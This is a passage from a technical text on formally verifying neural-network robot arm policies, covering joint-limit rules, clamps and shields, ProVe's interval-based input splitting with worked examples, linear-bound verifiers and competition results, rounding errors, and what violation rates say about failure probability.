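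Finally, the network may choose a permitted rotation that drives the arm into the table. The joint-limit rule still holds, since it only concerns one rotation of one joint. A rule about the table would need its own region, containing the joint angles that put some part of the arm just above the surface. If the table never moves, one could cover that region with many small boxes and forbid the downward rotations in each. Otherwise the rule also depends on the table's position, which is not among the nine inputs, so no property of this network can express it. Even with a longer list of rules, proving that each one holds would not show that together they prevent accidents.

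### The clamp objection

An engineer might reasonably question whether joint limits need formal verification, since one line of code in the controller can refuse any command that would take a joint past its limit. This clamp works for every network, however well or badly trained, and needs no proof.

The clamp protects the arm better, and it makes one use of the verifier look unnecessary. That use is the "simple controller" that Corsi and colleagues proposed in 2021, which stores the violating sub-regions and checks at every step whether the current input lies in one of them. For the arm, this check took less than the 0.01 seconds that a movement takes, but at a violation rate of about 12 percent it would have taken 1.02 seconds. For a one-step rule, it is quicker to check directly whether the joint is at its limit and the network has chosen the forbidden rotation. The controller already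 knows the current input and the network's choice, so this takes two comparisons and no stored list.

Verifying the rule can still be useful because it tests what the network has learned. If the Panda policy avoids the forbidden rotations at every posture and target, it has generalised well beyond the situations it met in training. If it doesn't, its scores are wrong in part of the region and may also be wrong nearby, where no clamp would prevent the resulting movement. Corsi and colleagues similarly describe their rules as checks that the policy makes rational decisions. Errors at the limit are plausibly a sign of errors elsewhere, but this does not follow from the rule.

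A violation can come from a small or a large error in the network, depending on how training treated the limit. Suppose the simulator ignored forbidden commands, so that a turn to the left at the limit only wasted a step. With a reward of 1 for reaching the target, none for anything else and a discount factor of 0.99, the correct score for a wasted step is 1 percent below the best score. A small error in the network could then give the forbidden rotation the highest score. If the simulator instead ended the episode with a large penalty, the correct scores would be far apart, and the same violation would point to a much bigger error.

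A clamp can also leave the arm stuck. If it cancels the forbidden command and the target doesn't move, all nine inputs stay the same, so the policy selects the same forbidden rotation at every later step. The arm stays within its limits but never reaches the target. A clamp could instead execute the highest-scoring permitted rotation, but the next decision might bring the joint back to the limit, and the arm could move back and forth indefinitely. This argument relies on the policy being deterministic, not on an experiment. Corsi's thesis describes a related problem, in which hard-coded restrictions during training can make a policy so cautious that it tends to do nothing.

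Experiments with mobile robots give some idea of how much enforcing safety reduces task success. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) tested a shield, a program that replaces unsafe actions before the robot carries them out. In simulation, the shield removed all violations. The success rate fell by 0 to 2.4 percentage points in three of the four set-ups, and from 80.1 to 68.2 percent in the fourth, even though the shield replaced only 1.13 percent of the actions there. On a real wheeled robot, the shield reduced the collision rate from 27.8 percent to zero and left the success rate unchanged at 61.1 percent.

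Verification before deployment shows where a shield or clamp might have to correct the policy's actions, and therefore how much the policy might depend on it. For joint limits, it is sensible to verify the network and also install a clamp, which enforces the limits during operation.

### Rules over camera images

The joint-limit rule is easy to write because every input has a known meaning. "The first joint is at its left limit" becomes *x*₀ = 1, and "whatever the target" means that each of the three target inputs can take any value from 0 to 1. Most recent arm policies also take in camera images, and individual pixels have no such meaning.

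Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, ran into this problem with a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. Its input was a greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels, or 128 values. To state a region, they would have had to define every combination of pixel values that looks like a runway. Sensible ranges would have been easy to write down for a controller with only two inputs, the aircraft's position and heading error.

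The Stanford team solved this by training a second network to generate the image from the aircraft's position, its heading error, and two numbers that account for other variation, such as the visibility of the centre line. Joined to the controller, it forms a single network with four inputs, so the region is a box again. The team could then prove that the aircraft would stay on the runway.

The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. To see how much that leaves out, Katz and colleagues measured the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator could produce. All 10,000 training images showed the same 200-metre stretch of runway in a flight simulator. Images of a kitchen table, with its changing objects, hands and shadows, would be much harder to imitate. Three years later, *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) still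 found no established way to model the range of real images that a controller might receive.

The joint-limit rule is still easy to write for a vision-based policy that also receives the joint angles. The input region fixes the first joint at its limit and lets every pixel take any value, and the policy must not turn the joint further, whatever the image. The rule is demanding, since nearly all combinations of pixel values look like static. "Do not move towards a person's hand" cannot be written this way, because its input region is the set of images that contain a hand.

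Manganaris and colleagues explain that a formal specification needs a labelling function, which determines which basic statements, such as "the conference room is busy", are true in each state. Labelling only requires comparing two numbers when the state gives joint angles, but for images it usually requires another neural network, which can be wrong.

### Vision-based and language-conditioned policies

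The outputs of these policies have also changed. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces robot actions. In π₀.₅ and GR00T, two such models that Luo and colleagues describe, the part that produces the movements gradually turns random noise into a short sequence of actions. These models don't produce twelve scores to compare, so a joint-limit rule would have to be an interval property on the commands and hold for every possible draw of the noise.

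The networks are also far too large for current verifiers, and their structure makes them harder to verify. Marzari and colleagues note that many are transformers, whose attention layers, unlike ReLU layers, are not piecewise linear, and which process histories of varying length. They list verifying such policies as an open problem.

One response is to verify only a small part of the policy. In FEARL, the system used in the shield experiments, Corsi and colleagues split the policy in two. A large model condenses the image and the instruction into a short list of numbers between −1 and 1, called the context. A small network with two layers of 32 units then chooses the action from the context and a few safety readings, such as distances to obstacles. The rules apply to the small network and must hold for every possible context. If they do, the robot obeys them even when the large model misreads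 the scene.

The large part was SmolVLA, a ready-made vision-language-action model, and the small network took 11 distance readings and 16 context numbers as inputs. The verifier certified 91.2 percent of the small network's input domain in about 45 minutes. This guarantee is statistical, not a strict proof. With 99.99 percent confidence, at most 0.5 percent of the certified volume violates the rules. For robots with a fixed list of actions, a violation may be defined as an output whose most probable action is prohibited. This definition is enough only if the robot always takes the most probable action.

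FEARL used mobile robots, but the joint-limit rule would fit the same design. The safety readings would be the six joint angles, the context would replace the target coordinates, and the formula would hardly change. The design cannot express a rule about an object that appears only in the image, such as Corsi and colleagues' example of a glass that should not be placed near the edge of a table.

Rules about objects are easier to write in a simulator, which tracks where everything is. *MANIGUARD* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives safety rules for 200 household tasks in a temporal logic, a notation for what must be true during a run. Some conditions must hold at every step, while others must hold until something else has happened. For example, a cup must stay upright until it is over the sink. A program converts each rule into a monitor that follows the simulation and flags the step at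 which the policy breaks the rule.

This kind of monitoring is still testing, but it did uncover a problem with rules that only forbid things. A policy can satisfy them by doing nothing. Policies that had not been trained further for the tasks appeared to be 78 to 83 percent safe, but in many runs they never touched the relevant objects. In the runs where they did, they broke the rules 30 to 54 percent of the time. The Panda policy cannot satisfy a rule by doing nothing, because it has no output for standing still.

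A system can also leave the policy unverified and check each movement just before the robot makes it. In *LEAP* (Fan, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a language model uses Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, to describe all the valid ways to perform a task. The system then selects one movement and checks it against that description with exact interval arithmetic. A joint limit is easy to include because it concerns the planned angles, not the image. But the check covers only what the description states, as Fan and colleagues acknowledge, so a movement can pass and still be dangerous if the language model left out a condition.

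## Checking a property by cutting its input region into pieces

To check the joint-limit rule on the Panda network, a verifier has to compare twelve scores over a region with eight free inputs. ProVe does this by bounding the scores on boxes of inputs and cutting any undecided box into pieces.

### Interval propagation

Interval propagation carries a lower and an upper bound through the network layer by layer. Suppose an input to a unit lies between *l* and *u*, and the unit multiplies it by the weight *w*. With a positive weight, the smallest product is *wl* and the largest is *wu*. A negative weight reverses this, so the smallest is *wu* and the largest is *wl*. In their 2021 paper, Corsi and colleagues cover both cases with one pair of formulas:

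lower bound = max(*w*, 0) · *l* + min(*w*, 0) · *u*

upper bound = max(*w*, 0) · *u* + min(*w*, 0) · *l*

The verifier adds up these bounds over all the unit's inputs, adds the unit's offset to both totals, and applies ReLU to both. The last step is valid because ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the smallest input gives the smallest output. The method also works for other common functions with this property, such as the hyperbolic tangent.

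The resulting bounds are often too wide because the calculation does not account for different units depending on the same inputs. Suppose *t* lies between 0 and 1, one unit computes ReLU(2*t* − 1) and another computes ReLU(1 − *t*). Each ranges from 0 to 1, so interval propagation puts their sum between 0 and 2. But the two units are never both near 1, and their sum stays between 0.5 and 1. Cutting the interval at 0.5 makes the bounds exact on the left half and narrows them to 0 and 1.5 on the right half. In general, the excess width shrinks roughly in proportion to the size of the piece.

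To compare two scores, ProVe uses a rule from interval arithmetic: if the upper bound of one score is below the lower bound of another, the first score is lower at every input in the box. For the joint-limit rule, let *L*ⱼ and *U*ⱼ be the bounds on the score *y*ⱼ, with *y*₀ as the forbidden rotation. The verdict on a box is then

- proved if *U*₀ < max(*L*₁, …, *L*₁₁),
- violated if *L*₀ ≥ max(*U*₁, …, *U*₁₁),
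- undecided otherwise.

### A worked example with two scores

Imagine an arm with a single joint. Its network receives the joint's scaled angle *a* and the target's position *t*, and it computes two scores:

outward = ReLU(2*t* − *a*)

inward = ReLU(*a* − *t*)

When *a* = 1, the joint is at its limit, and turning outward would take it past that limit. The rule is that when *a* = 1, the outward score must not be the highest for any *t* between 0 and 1.

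On the whole interval, 2*t* − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so the outward score lies between 0 and 1. The inward score also lies between 0 and 1. The ranges overlap, so the verifier cuts the interval in half and continues with whichever piece is still undecided.

| Cut at | Piece | Outward score | Inward score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | undecided |
| 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 to 1 | proved |
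| | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | undecided |
| 0.75 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.5 | undecided |
| | 0.75 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.25 | violated |
| 0.625 | 0.5 to 0.625 | 0 to 0.25 | 0.375 to 0.5 | proved |
| | 0.625 to 0.75 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.375 | undecided |
| 0.6875 | 0.625 to 0.6875 | 0.25 to 0.375 | 0.3125 to 0.375 | undecided |
| | 0.6875 to 0.75 | 0.375 to 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.3125 | violated |

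After four cuts, the proved pieces have a total length of 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625 and the violated pieces a total length of 0.25 + 0.0625 = 0.3125. The remaining 0.0625 is undecided, so the violating share is between 0.3125 and 0.375. The exact share is 1/3, because the two scores are equal at *t* = 2/3, where 2*t* − 1 = 1 − *t*, and the outward score is higher for every target beyond that.

A single test at *t* = 1 is enough to show that the rule is false, because the outward score there is 1 and the inward score is 0. The four cuts also show where the rule fails and over how much of the region, which is the basis of the violation rate.

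### Pieces that stay undecided

More cuts would narrow the undecided piece but never remove it. Both scores equal 1/3 at *t* = 2/3, so the two score ranges overlap on any piece that contains this point, however small it is. Repeated halving never cuts exactly at 2/3, and a cut there would not help because both new pieces would include that point.

The ranges overlap because the verifier bounds each score separately and so does not record which values occur together. Loose bounds are not the cause, since every range in the table is exact. A program that kept cutting until nothing was undecided would never finish, so ProVe needs a smallest piece size, ε. For this reason, Corsi and colleagues describe the tool as "sound and ε-complete" in a 2024 paper.

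With one free input, the crossing is a single point, so only one piece remains undecided after each cut. With eight free inputs, the crossing is usually a seven-dimensional surface, and the pieces that touch it remain undecided. Halving every side of every piece multiplies the total number of pieces by 2⁸ = 256 and the number of undecided pieces by about 2⁷ = 128, so the undecided share of the volume falls by about half in each round.

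### The ProVe algorithm

ProVe takes a trained network, an input region, a property and the value of ε. It cuts the region in two along one input, bounds the scores on each piece by interval propagation, and applies the comparison rule. It sets aside the pieces where the property is proved or violated, adds the volume of the violated ones to a running total, and repeats these steps on the undecided pieces. When no undecided pieces are left, or those that remain have reached the smallest size, ProVe returns the list of violated pieces and their share of the region's volume.

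Each piece is independent of the others, so a graphics processor can handle many of them at once. Corsi and his co-workers designed the cutting step with this in mind. They store the pieces as rows of a matrix, with a lower and an upper bound for each input, so a piece of the Panda's input region takes up 18 numbers. Multiplying this matrix by a second, fixed matrix cuts every piece along the chosen input in a single operation. For one input with bounds *l* and *u*, an ordinary halving turns the row (*l*, *u*) into

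(*l*, (*l* + *u*)/2, (*l* + *u*)/2, *u*).

Splitting this row in the middle gives the two halves as separate rows. For example, (0, 1) first becomes (0, 0.5, 0.5, 1), which is then split into (0, 0.5) and (0.5, 1).

The published matrix instead replaces two of the 0.5 factors with 0.5 − ε and 0.5 + ε, to prevent endless cutting. Taken literally, with ε = 0.01, it cuts the interval from 0 to 1 into 0 to 0.49 and 0.51 to 1, and no later step would check the targets in between. Corsi's thesis, however, describes this step as rounding the midpoint once down and once up to a multiple of ε. Corsi argues that this misses no inputs, because no input recorded at that precision lies between the two values.

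That argument is enough for a sensor that reports readings in fixed steps, and for the wheeled robot the team set ε to the precision of its distance sensor. For the Panda, they set ε to the 2-degree rotation step. But an arm's target can be anywhere, so a proof for all targets needs halves that share their midpoint, with ε used only to decide when to stop cutting. This would be a small change to the program.

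The verifier also has to choose which input to cut next. The thesis compares three strategies on a simplified version of CartPole, a standard task in which a cart balances a pole. They cut a random input, the input with the widest remaining range, or the input with the largest weights in the first layer. Cutting the widest range worked best, and after 21 rounds it needed over 90 percent less memory than the worst case, in which no piece is settled early. However, this test had only two inputs, and in their 2020 paper Corsi and colleagues had found no significant advantage over random cuts.

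### What the cutting costs

Halving the range of each of the Panda's eight free inputs four times produces 2³² pieces, or about 4.3 billion. Each piece is still large, because it covers a sixteenth of every input's range. For a joint with as wide a range as the first joint, that is about 20 degrees.

Storing every piece as 18 single-precision numbers would take about 309 gigabytes. The desktop computer in the 2021 experiments had 16 gigabytes of memory, so it would have had to process the pieces in batches. Computing a lower and an upper bound for each piece with the network's 5,440 weights would take about 47 trillion multiplications, or about nine seconds on a processor that performed five trillion a second. A fifth round of halvings on all eight inputs would raise the time to 40 minutes, and a sixth to about a week.

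Cutting the whole region into pieces of the smallest size is not feasible. Halving a 332-degree range seven times leaves pieces of about 2.6 degrees, still larger than one rotation step. Halving all eight input ranges seven times would produce 2⁵⁶ pieces, or about 7 × 10¹⁶. ProVe is practical only when it can decide whether the property holds for most of the region while the pieces are still large.

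The thesis gives an even larger figure for the worst-case running time, but this appears to be an algebra error. Its formula contains 2 raised to the power *I*(*I* + 1)/2, where *I* is the number of rounds. If the number of pieces doubles in every round, the total over all rounds is only 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(*I*−1) = 2^*I* − 1. For 32 rounds, that is about 2³² instead of 2⁵²⁸, though the running time is still exponential in the number of inputs.

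### ProVe and Neurify

The 2021 paper compares ProVe with Neurify, a 2018 verifier, on 15 standard properties of the aircraft collision-avoidance networks. Neurify needs fewer pieces because it computes tighter bounds, using linear formulas in the inputs instead of plain numbers. ProVe's bounds are looser, but it can compute many of them in parallel.

ProVe checked all 15 properties in 1,163 seconds and Neurify in 25,527, which makes ProVe about 22 times faster. Most of this difference comes from the second property, which took Neurify 19,352 seconds, three quarters of its total, and ProVe 340. On the other 14 combined, ProVe was about 7.5 times faster, and its median speedup across all 15 was 4.3 times. ProVe was slower on four properties, one of them by only 0.04 seconds. Corsi and his co-authors attribute the slower results to the time spent loading data onto the graphics processor, which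 matters most for properties that are quick to check.

The published figures contain two inconsistencies. The individual times for Neurify add up to 25,489 seconds, not the published total of 25,527. For the last property, the table gives 1,136.55 seconds against 8.22 but a speed-up of only 16.61, which matches a time of 136.55 seconds. Neither inconsistency changes the overall result.

The comparison is evidence that ProVe is fast on the aircraft networks, but only weak evidence that it would be fast on the arm. The aircraft networks have five inputs, while the Panda's rules leave eight free, and the worst-case computation grows exponentially with the number of free inputs. The comparison also doesn't separate the method from the hardware, because ProVe was written for a graphics processor and Neurify was not.

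### Comparing scores directly

Corsi and his co-authors justified a new tool partly by arguing that earlier verifiers bound each output separately and so cannot directly determine which output is higher. This argument is only partly right, as a simple example shows.

For *t* between 0 and 1, the score *t* + 0.1 is always higher than the score *t*. But their separate ranges, 0.1 to 1.1 and 0 to 1, overlap, so comparing these ranges can't prove it. On a piece of width *w* that starts at *l*, the lower score is at most *l* + *w* and the higher score is at least *l* + 0.1, so the comparison works only when *w* is below 0.1. Repeatedly halving the interval gives widths of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625, so the proof needs 16 pieces.

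Bounding the difference between the scores shows which is higher without any cuts, because (*t* + 0.1) − *t* = 0.1 is positive everywhere. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) does this with an extra layer. The verifier has to combine the weights first, so that the two *t* terms cancel, and then compute the range. Subtracting the two finished ranges would put the difference between −0.9 and 1.1, which doesn't rule out a negative value.

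So the 2021 argument applies to verifiers that use only a separate range for each score. Cutting the input region gets around that limit, but for most networks, subtracting the scores does so with much less computation. The change to the network that the paper describes as extra manual work is now routine. Competition tools read properties in a standard format called VNN-LIB, which can describe a counterexample as a list of inequalities between outputs, such as *y*₀ ≥ *y*ⱼ for each of the other eleven scores. Marzari and colleagues, including one of ProVe's original authors, state in a 2026 survey that off-the-shelf verifiers can check such rankings of actions directly.

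### Linear bounds

A verifier bounds the difference between two scores best if it tracks how each score depends on the inputs. Plain interval arithmetic discards this information at every layer. Linear relaxation, which the strongest current tools use, keeps some of it by bounding each unit's output between two linear functions.

If a ReLU unit's input *z* lies between *l* < 0 and *u* > 0, its output lies below the line *u*(*z* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*) and above any line α*z* with α between 0 and 1. In the worked example, *z* = 2*t* − 1 ranges from −1 to 1. The upper line is then (*z* + 1)/2 = *t*, and with α = 1 the lower line is 2*t* − 1. The inward score is exactly 1 − *t*. Subtracting it gives

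3*t* − 2 ≤ outward − inward ≤ 2*t* − 1.

The rule holds for *t* below 0.5, where the right-hand side is negative, and fails for *t* above 2/3, where the left-hand side is positive. A single pass over the whole interval has found the violated part exactly, whereas using separate ranges did not determine whether the rule held anywhere.

The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, is built on such bounds. The α refers to the adjustable slopes, which the program tunes to make the bounds as tight as it can, and the β refers to its method for taking account of cuts. The 2025 version added a step that removes the part of a piece where the bounds already prove the property, such as the targets below 0.5 in the example. Its developers report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) that this step reduced the running time by more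 than half on one family of control problems.

### Complete verification

A complete verifier can find the exact crossing, which no number of halvings would reach, by splitting the problem by whether each ReLU unit is on or off. In the worked example, only the outward unit changes state. When it is off, *t* is at most 0.5, the outward score is 0 and the inward score is at least 0.5, so the rule holds. When it is on, the outward score minus the inward score is exactly 3*t* − 2, so the rule fails for *t* above 2/3.

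Larger networks have too many cases to check one by one. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in the Reluplex paper that deciding whether a ReLU network has a violating input is NP-complete. A proposed violation is therefore quick to check, but finding one is at least as hard as solving any other problem whose answers are quick to check.

The reason is that ReLU units can compute logic. If *p*, *q* and *r* are each 0 or 1, the formula 1 − ReLU(1 − *p* − *q* − *r*) equals 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. For *p* between 0 and 1, the formula *p* − ReLU(2*p* − 1) is zero only if *p* is exactly 0 or 1, so a property can exclude the values in between by requiring this formula to be zero. With enough of these formulas, someone could build a network that violates its property only at the solutions of a given logic puzzle. A verifier that was always fast would then solve every such puzzle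 quickly.

NP-completeness describes the worst case, and a trained arm policy is not built to encode a logic problem. Still, a tool that was fast on earlier networks may be slow on the next one. Whether to cut inputs or units depends on the problem. PyRAT's developers, working on another verifier, cut the inputs for smaller networks and problems, and the units for larger ReLU networks. The Panda policy has eight free inputs and 128 hidden units, so cutting inputs is a sensible first choice. ProVe can also pass its pieces to a complete verifier, and a later version does this with Marabou, the successor to Reluplex.

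### Current verifiers and their scale

Since 2020, an annual competition has compared neural network verifiers on cloud computers of equal cost. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. In 2025, α,β-CROWN came first, followed by NeuralSAT and PyRAT. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN won again, ahead of Vibecheck and PyRAT.

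Of the 3,373 problems in the main track in 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164, or 94 percent, and the newcomer Vibecheck solved 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had created Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. As in the year before, the best tools computed linear bounds on graphics processors and divided the problem when the bounds were too loose. In 2021, Corsi and colleagues considered such bounds difficult to compute in parallel. This was a main reason ProVe used simpler intervals, but it no longer holds.

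The results also suggest that cutting is still needed, even with better bounds. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, searches for a counterexample and then computes linear bounds once, without dividing the problem. It proved 544 properties, while α,β-CROWN, which uses the same kind of bounds but also divides the problem, proved 1,982. Some of the gap may come from tuning and hardware, since SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor, but the gap is probably too large for these to explain all of it.

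The networks in the competition range from a few hundred parameters to 138 million. Size alone is a poor measure of how hard a network is to verify, because the largest networks are checked only on very small input regions.

| Network | Parameters | Free inputs | Input region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | the whole state space |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | part of the state space |
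| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | small changes to one image |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | up to about 150,000 | changes to one or more pixels of an image |
| Panda policy, one joint-limit rule | 5,580 | 8 | every posture and target with the joint at its limit |

The control-system certificate problems are the closest match to the Panda's. Their networks are similar in size, and the property must hold everywhere, not just near a few examples. But the Panda's rule has at least two more free inputs, so success on those problems does not guarantee success on the arm. The best tools can fail even on small regions. On six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify, α,β-CROWN failed to reach a verdict within 1,000 seconds on 5 percent of 60,000 problems, and on 14 percent of the problems for the worst classifier.

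Marzari and colleagues compared verification tools for reinforcement-learning policies on the aircraft networks and on three other tasks, including CartPole and a simulated moon landing. Many tools performed about equally on the aircraft networks. On the other policies, tools based on bounds scaled better than exact solvers, and α,β-CROWN was among the most promising. An engineer who only wants to know whether the Panda policy can ever break a joint-limit rule would now do better to start with a bound-based tool than with the original ProVe. But ProVe also measures how much of the region fails, a harder problem that most competition tools do not address.

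### Bounds estimated from samples

In 2020, Corsi and colleagues proposed a semi-formal method that cuts the input region and compares score ranges in the same way as ProVe, but takes each range from the lowest and highest scores on a sample of inputs.

One test compared estimates of an output's range over its entire input region. The true width of the range, estimated from ten million sampled inputs, was 0.0091. Twenty samples gave a width of 0.0063, while Neurify gave 11, about 1,200 times too wide. On three aircraft properties, the method ran 400 to 726 percent faster than Neurify, and their results differed by less than one percentage point.

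A range that is too wide at worst leaves a piece undecided, and the verifier can cut it again. But if a range is too narrow, two scores can look separate when they are not, and the verifier then gives a wrong verdict and never returns to that piece.

In the worked example, suppose the method samples the targets 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. The outward scores are 0, 0, 0 and 0.2, and the inward scores are 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4. The estimated ranges, 0 to 0.2 and 0.4 to 0.9, do not overlap, so the method reports the rule as proved for every target, although it fails for a third of them. Twenty random samples would almost certainly include at least one of these failures, but if failures filled only 1 percent of a piece, all twenty samples would miss them 82 percent of the time.

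Corsi and his co-authors acknowledged that underestimated bounds are not acceptable for formal verification. They intended the method for quickly ranking many trained policies, where small errors may not matter. SobolBox, an entry in the 2025 and 2026 competitions, uses the same approach and can report a property as proved based on sampled bounds. Its developer describes those answers as "high-confidence but unsound".

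Sampling can still make a sound verifier faster. Several competition tools first test some inputs for a counterexample, and only if they find none do they calculate bounds, which is slower.

### Rounding errors

The mathematics of interval propagation assumes exact numbers, but computers round. Single-precision arithmetic, the usual choice for neural networks, keeps about seven decimal digits. In this format, 100 million plus 1 is still 100 million, so subtracting 100 million afterwards gives 0, whereas subtracting it before adding 1 gives 1. Murray (2026) explains in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that rounding affects a proof through both the verifier's own calculations and the network that runs on the machine.

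The standard solution to the first problem is for the verifier to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up as it computes them, so that the interval still contains the exact value. This widens the bounds very slightly. The ProVe algorithm published by Corsi and colleagues does not include this step, so a strict proof would require adding it.

Rounding in the network itself is harder to deal with, because the verifier's proof is about an idealised network that differs slightly from the one that moves the arm. Murray tested how much this matters with a verifier for image classifiers that was itself formally proved correct for exact arithmetic. It computes a limit on how fast the scores can change, and certifies an image if, within that limit, no permitted change to the image could erase the highest score's lead. For all three ordinary single-precision networks, Murray found certified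 inputs that the running network classified differently after a permitted change.

These changes were only between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ in total size. A search among ordinary images found no false certificate at the sizes researchers normally use, from 0.141 to 0.3. With half-precision arithmetic, which keeps only about three digits, false certificates appeared for changes between about 0.0004 and 0.009. Someone who controls the weights can also build a network with much larger rounding errors, and Murray obtained false certificates for ordinary test images this way.

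The risk for an honestly trained arm policy is therefore small but not zero. A unit in the Panda network adds up at most 64 products. In single precision, the rounding error of that sum is at worst about four millionths of the combined size of its terms. In the worked example, the ranges on every decided piece are at least 0.0625 apart, so errors of that size could not change a verdict there, though they could on a piece where the ranges barely separate. Murray calculates the largest possible rounding error over the whole region and requires a lead greater than that. For the arm, this would mean replacing *y*₀ < max(*y*₁, …, *y*₁₁) with *y*₀ + *m* < max(*y*₁, …, *y*₁₁), where *m* is large enough to cover the errors in both scores.

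Szász and colleagues point out that the order in which a computer adds numbers can depend on the hardware, the software library and how many inputs it processes at once, so the same weights may give slightly different scores on different machines. They showed that none of the verifiers they tested was sound for every such setting, although they used networks built to exploit the differences. If the machine always performs the same operations in the same order, bound propagation can remain sound by using that order and the same precision. Fixing the sequence of operations is realistic for a network as small as the Panda's, which could run on an ordinary processor.

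Rounding also complicates checking counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly missed the stated conditions. As Ladner and colleagues explain, one tool could then prove a property while another disproved it, and both answers could count as correct. Since 2026, the input must satisfy the conditions exactly. If the output misses them by up to 0.0001, the tool still earns its points, but its counterexample no longer counts against another tool's proof.

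Programming errors, which can make a tool give wrong answers even if its theory is sound, are probably a greater practical risk than rounding. In the 2026 competition, the organisers recorded 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN, but none for Vibecheck or PyRAT. Checking an important property with two independent verifiers is a sensible precaution. The organisers' longer-term goal is to require every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

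## Violation rate and the probability of failure

A single counterexample proves that a policy can break the joint-limit rule, but it does not show in how many postures this happens. Corsi and colleagues introduced two measures for this in 2020. The violation rate is the share of the input region's volume on which a property fails, and the safe rate is the remaining share. If a joint-limit rule has a violation rate of 10 percent, the policy has a one-in-ten chance of breaking it on an input drawn uniformly at random from the region.

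When a robot has several rules, Corsi and colleagues average their violation rates, which can hide large differences between rules. An average of about 8 percent over the Panda's twelve joint-limit rules could mean that each rule fails on about 8 percent of its region, or that one rule always fails and the other eleven always hold.

The violation rate also depends on how the designers encode the inputs. In the worked example with two scores, the rule fails for every target *t* above 2/3, so the violation rate is 1/3. If the network received *t*² instead and computed the same scores from it, the rule would fail above 4/9 and the violation rate would be 5/9, although the arm would behave identically. Including impossible inputs also changes the rate. If 48 percent of the targets in a region are out of reach and the network errs only on reachable ones, excluding the unreachable targets nearly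 doubles the violation rate. Two policies' violation rates are therefore comparable only if both policies use the same inputs and the same region.

### The undecided remainder

If a verifier stops while some pieces are still undecided, it can only give a range for each rate. Let *V*, *S* and *U* be the shares of the volume in violated, proved and undecided pieces, so that *V* + *S* + *U* = 1. Then

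*V* ≤ violation rate ≤ *V* + *U*,

*S* ≤ safe rate ≤ *S* + *U*.

In the worked example, four cuts left *S* at 0.625 and *U* at 0.0625, so the safe rate is between 62.5 and 68.75 percent.

Corsi and colleagues (2021) call the safe rate the complement of the violation rate, which is true when both rates are exact. When a program stops early, its totals for the violated and proved pieces do not add up to 100 percent. The violated total is then a lower bound on the violation rate, and 100 percent minus the proved total is an upper bound.

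The published ProVe algorithm counts only violated pieces, which would give the lower end, but it has no step for an undecided piece that has reached the smallest size. Corsi resolves this in his thesis by treating the inputs as discrete. The program rounds its cuts to multiples of ε, so the smallest pieces are single points. At these points the bounds equal the exact scores, which is enough to determine whether each point is a violation, except when scores tie. Corsi calls the result a "discretized but complete answer". The violation rate is then the share of grid points that are violations.

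Dividing the Panda's whole region into single grid points is not feasible, so some volume may stay undecided. Publishing both *V* and *V* + *U* would remove the ambiguity without extra work.

### The upper-bound claim

In 2021 Corsi and colleagues also called the violation rate "an upper bound for the actual probability of failure". They supported this with a figure from CartPole, the pole-balancing task, showing the states that occurred in 10,000 episodes next to the inputs that violate a safety property. The violating inputs lie in regions the policy rarely visits. The thesis repeats the claim and the figure.

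The pattern is plausible because training corrects mistakes mostly in states that the policy visits often, so the remaining mistakes tend to be elsewhere. But one picture of one task does not establish a bound, and counterexamples are easy to construct. Suppose the arm from the worked example picks parts from a bin, and 80 percent of the targets it receives at its joint limit are above 2/3. Its violation rate is still 1/3, but it makes the wrong choice in 80 percent of its decisions at that limit.

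Corsi and colleagues were more careful in the 2020 paper. They wrote that the rates "do not measure the true probability of a property violation", because some inputs occur more often than others, and that the rates usually give an "upper or lower bound". This allows for cases like the bin, but readers can't tell from it which kind of bound applies.

A real arm could also break a rule more often than its violation rate suggests, even with an ordinary set of targets. Suppose a clamp cancels forbidden rotations, and the policy breaks the joint-limit rule on 0.1 percent of the region. The arm reaches its limit once in each of 1,000 episodes, at inputs spread evenly over the region. In 999 episodes it turns away at once. In the remaining episode it gets stuck at the clamp, and the policy chooses the forbidden rotation 900 times in a row. As a result, 900 of the 1,899 decisions at the limit, or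 47 percent, violate the rule.

The error rate can fall below the bound of 1/3 if it covers all the arm's decisions, not only those at the limit. If the arm with the bin is at its limit in 1 percent of its steps, only 0.8 percent of all its decisions are wrong. This rate is low only because the arm is rarely at the limit, and the violation rate does not measure how often that happens. The share of episodes with an error can still exceed 1/3. With 100 independent decisions per episode, an error rate of 0.8 percent would cause at least one error in 55 percent of episodes.

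### Weighting inputs by how often they occur

To get the probability of failure, each violating input has to count in proportion to how often it occurs. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability density of the inputs that the policy encounters inside the region *X*. The probability that a decision there breaks the rule is

*P* = ∫ *p*(*x*) d*x*, taken over the violating part of *X*.

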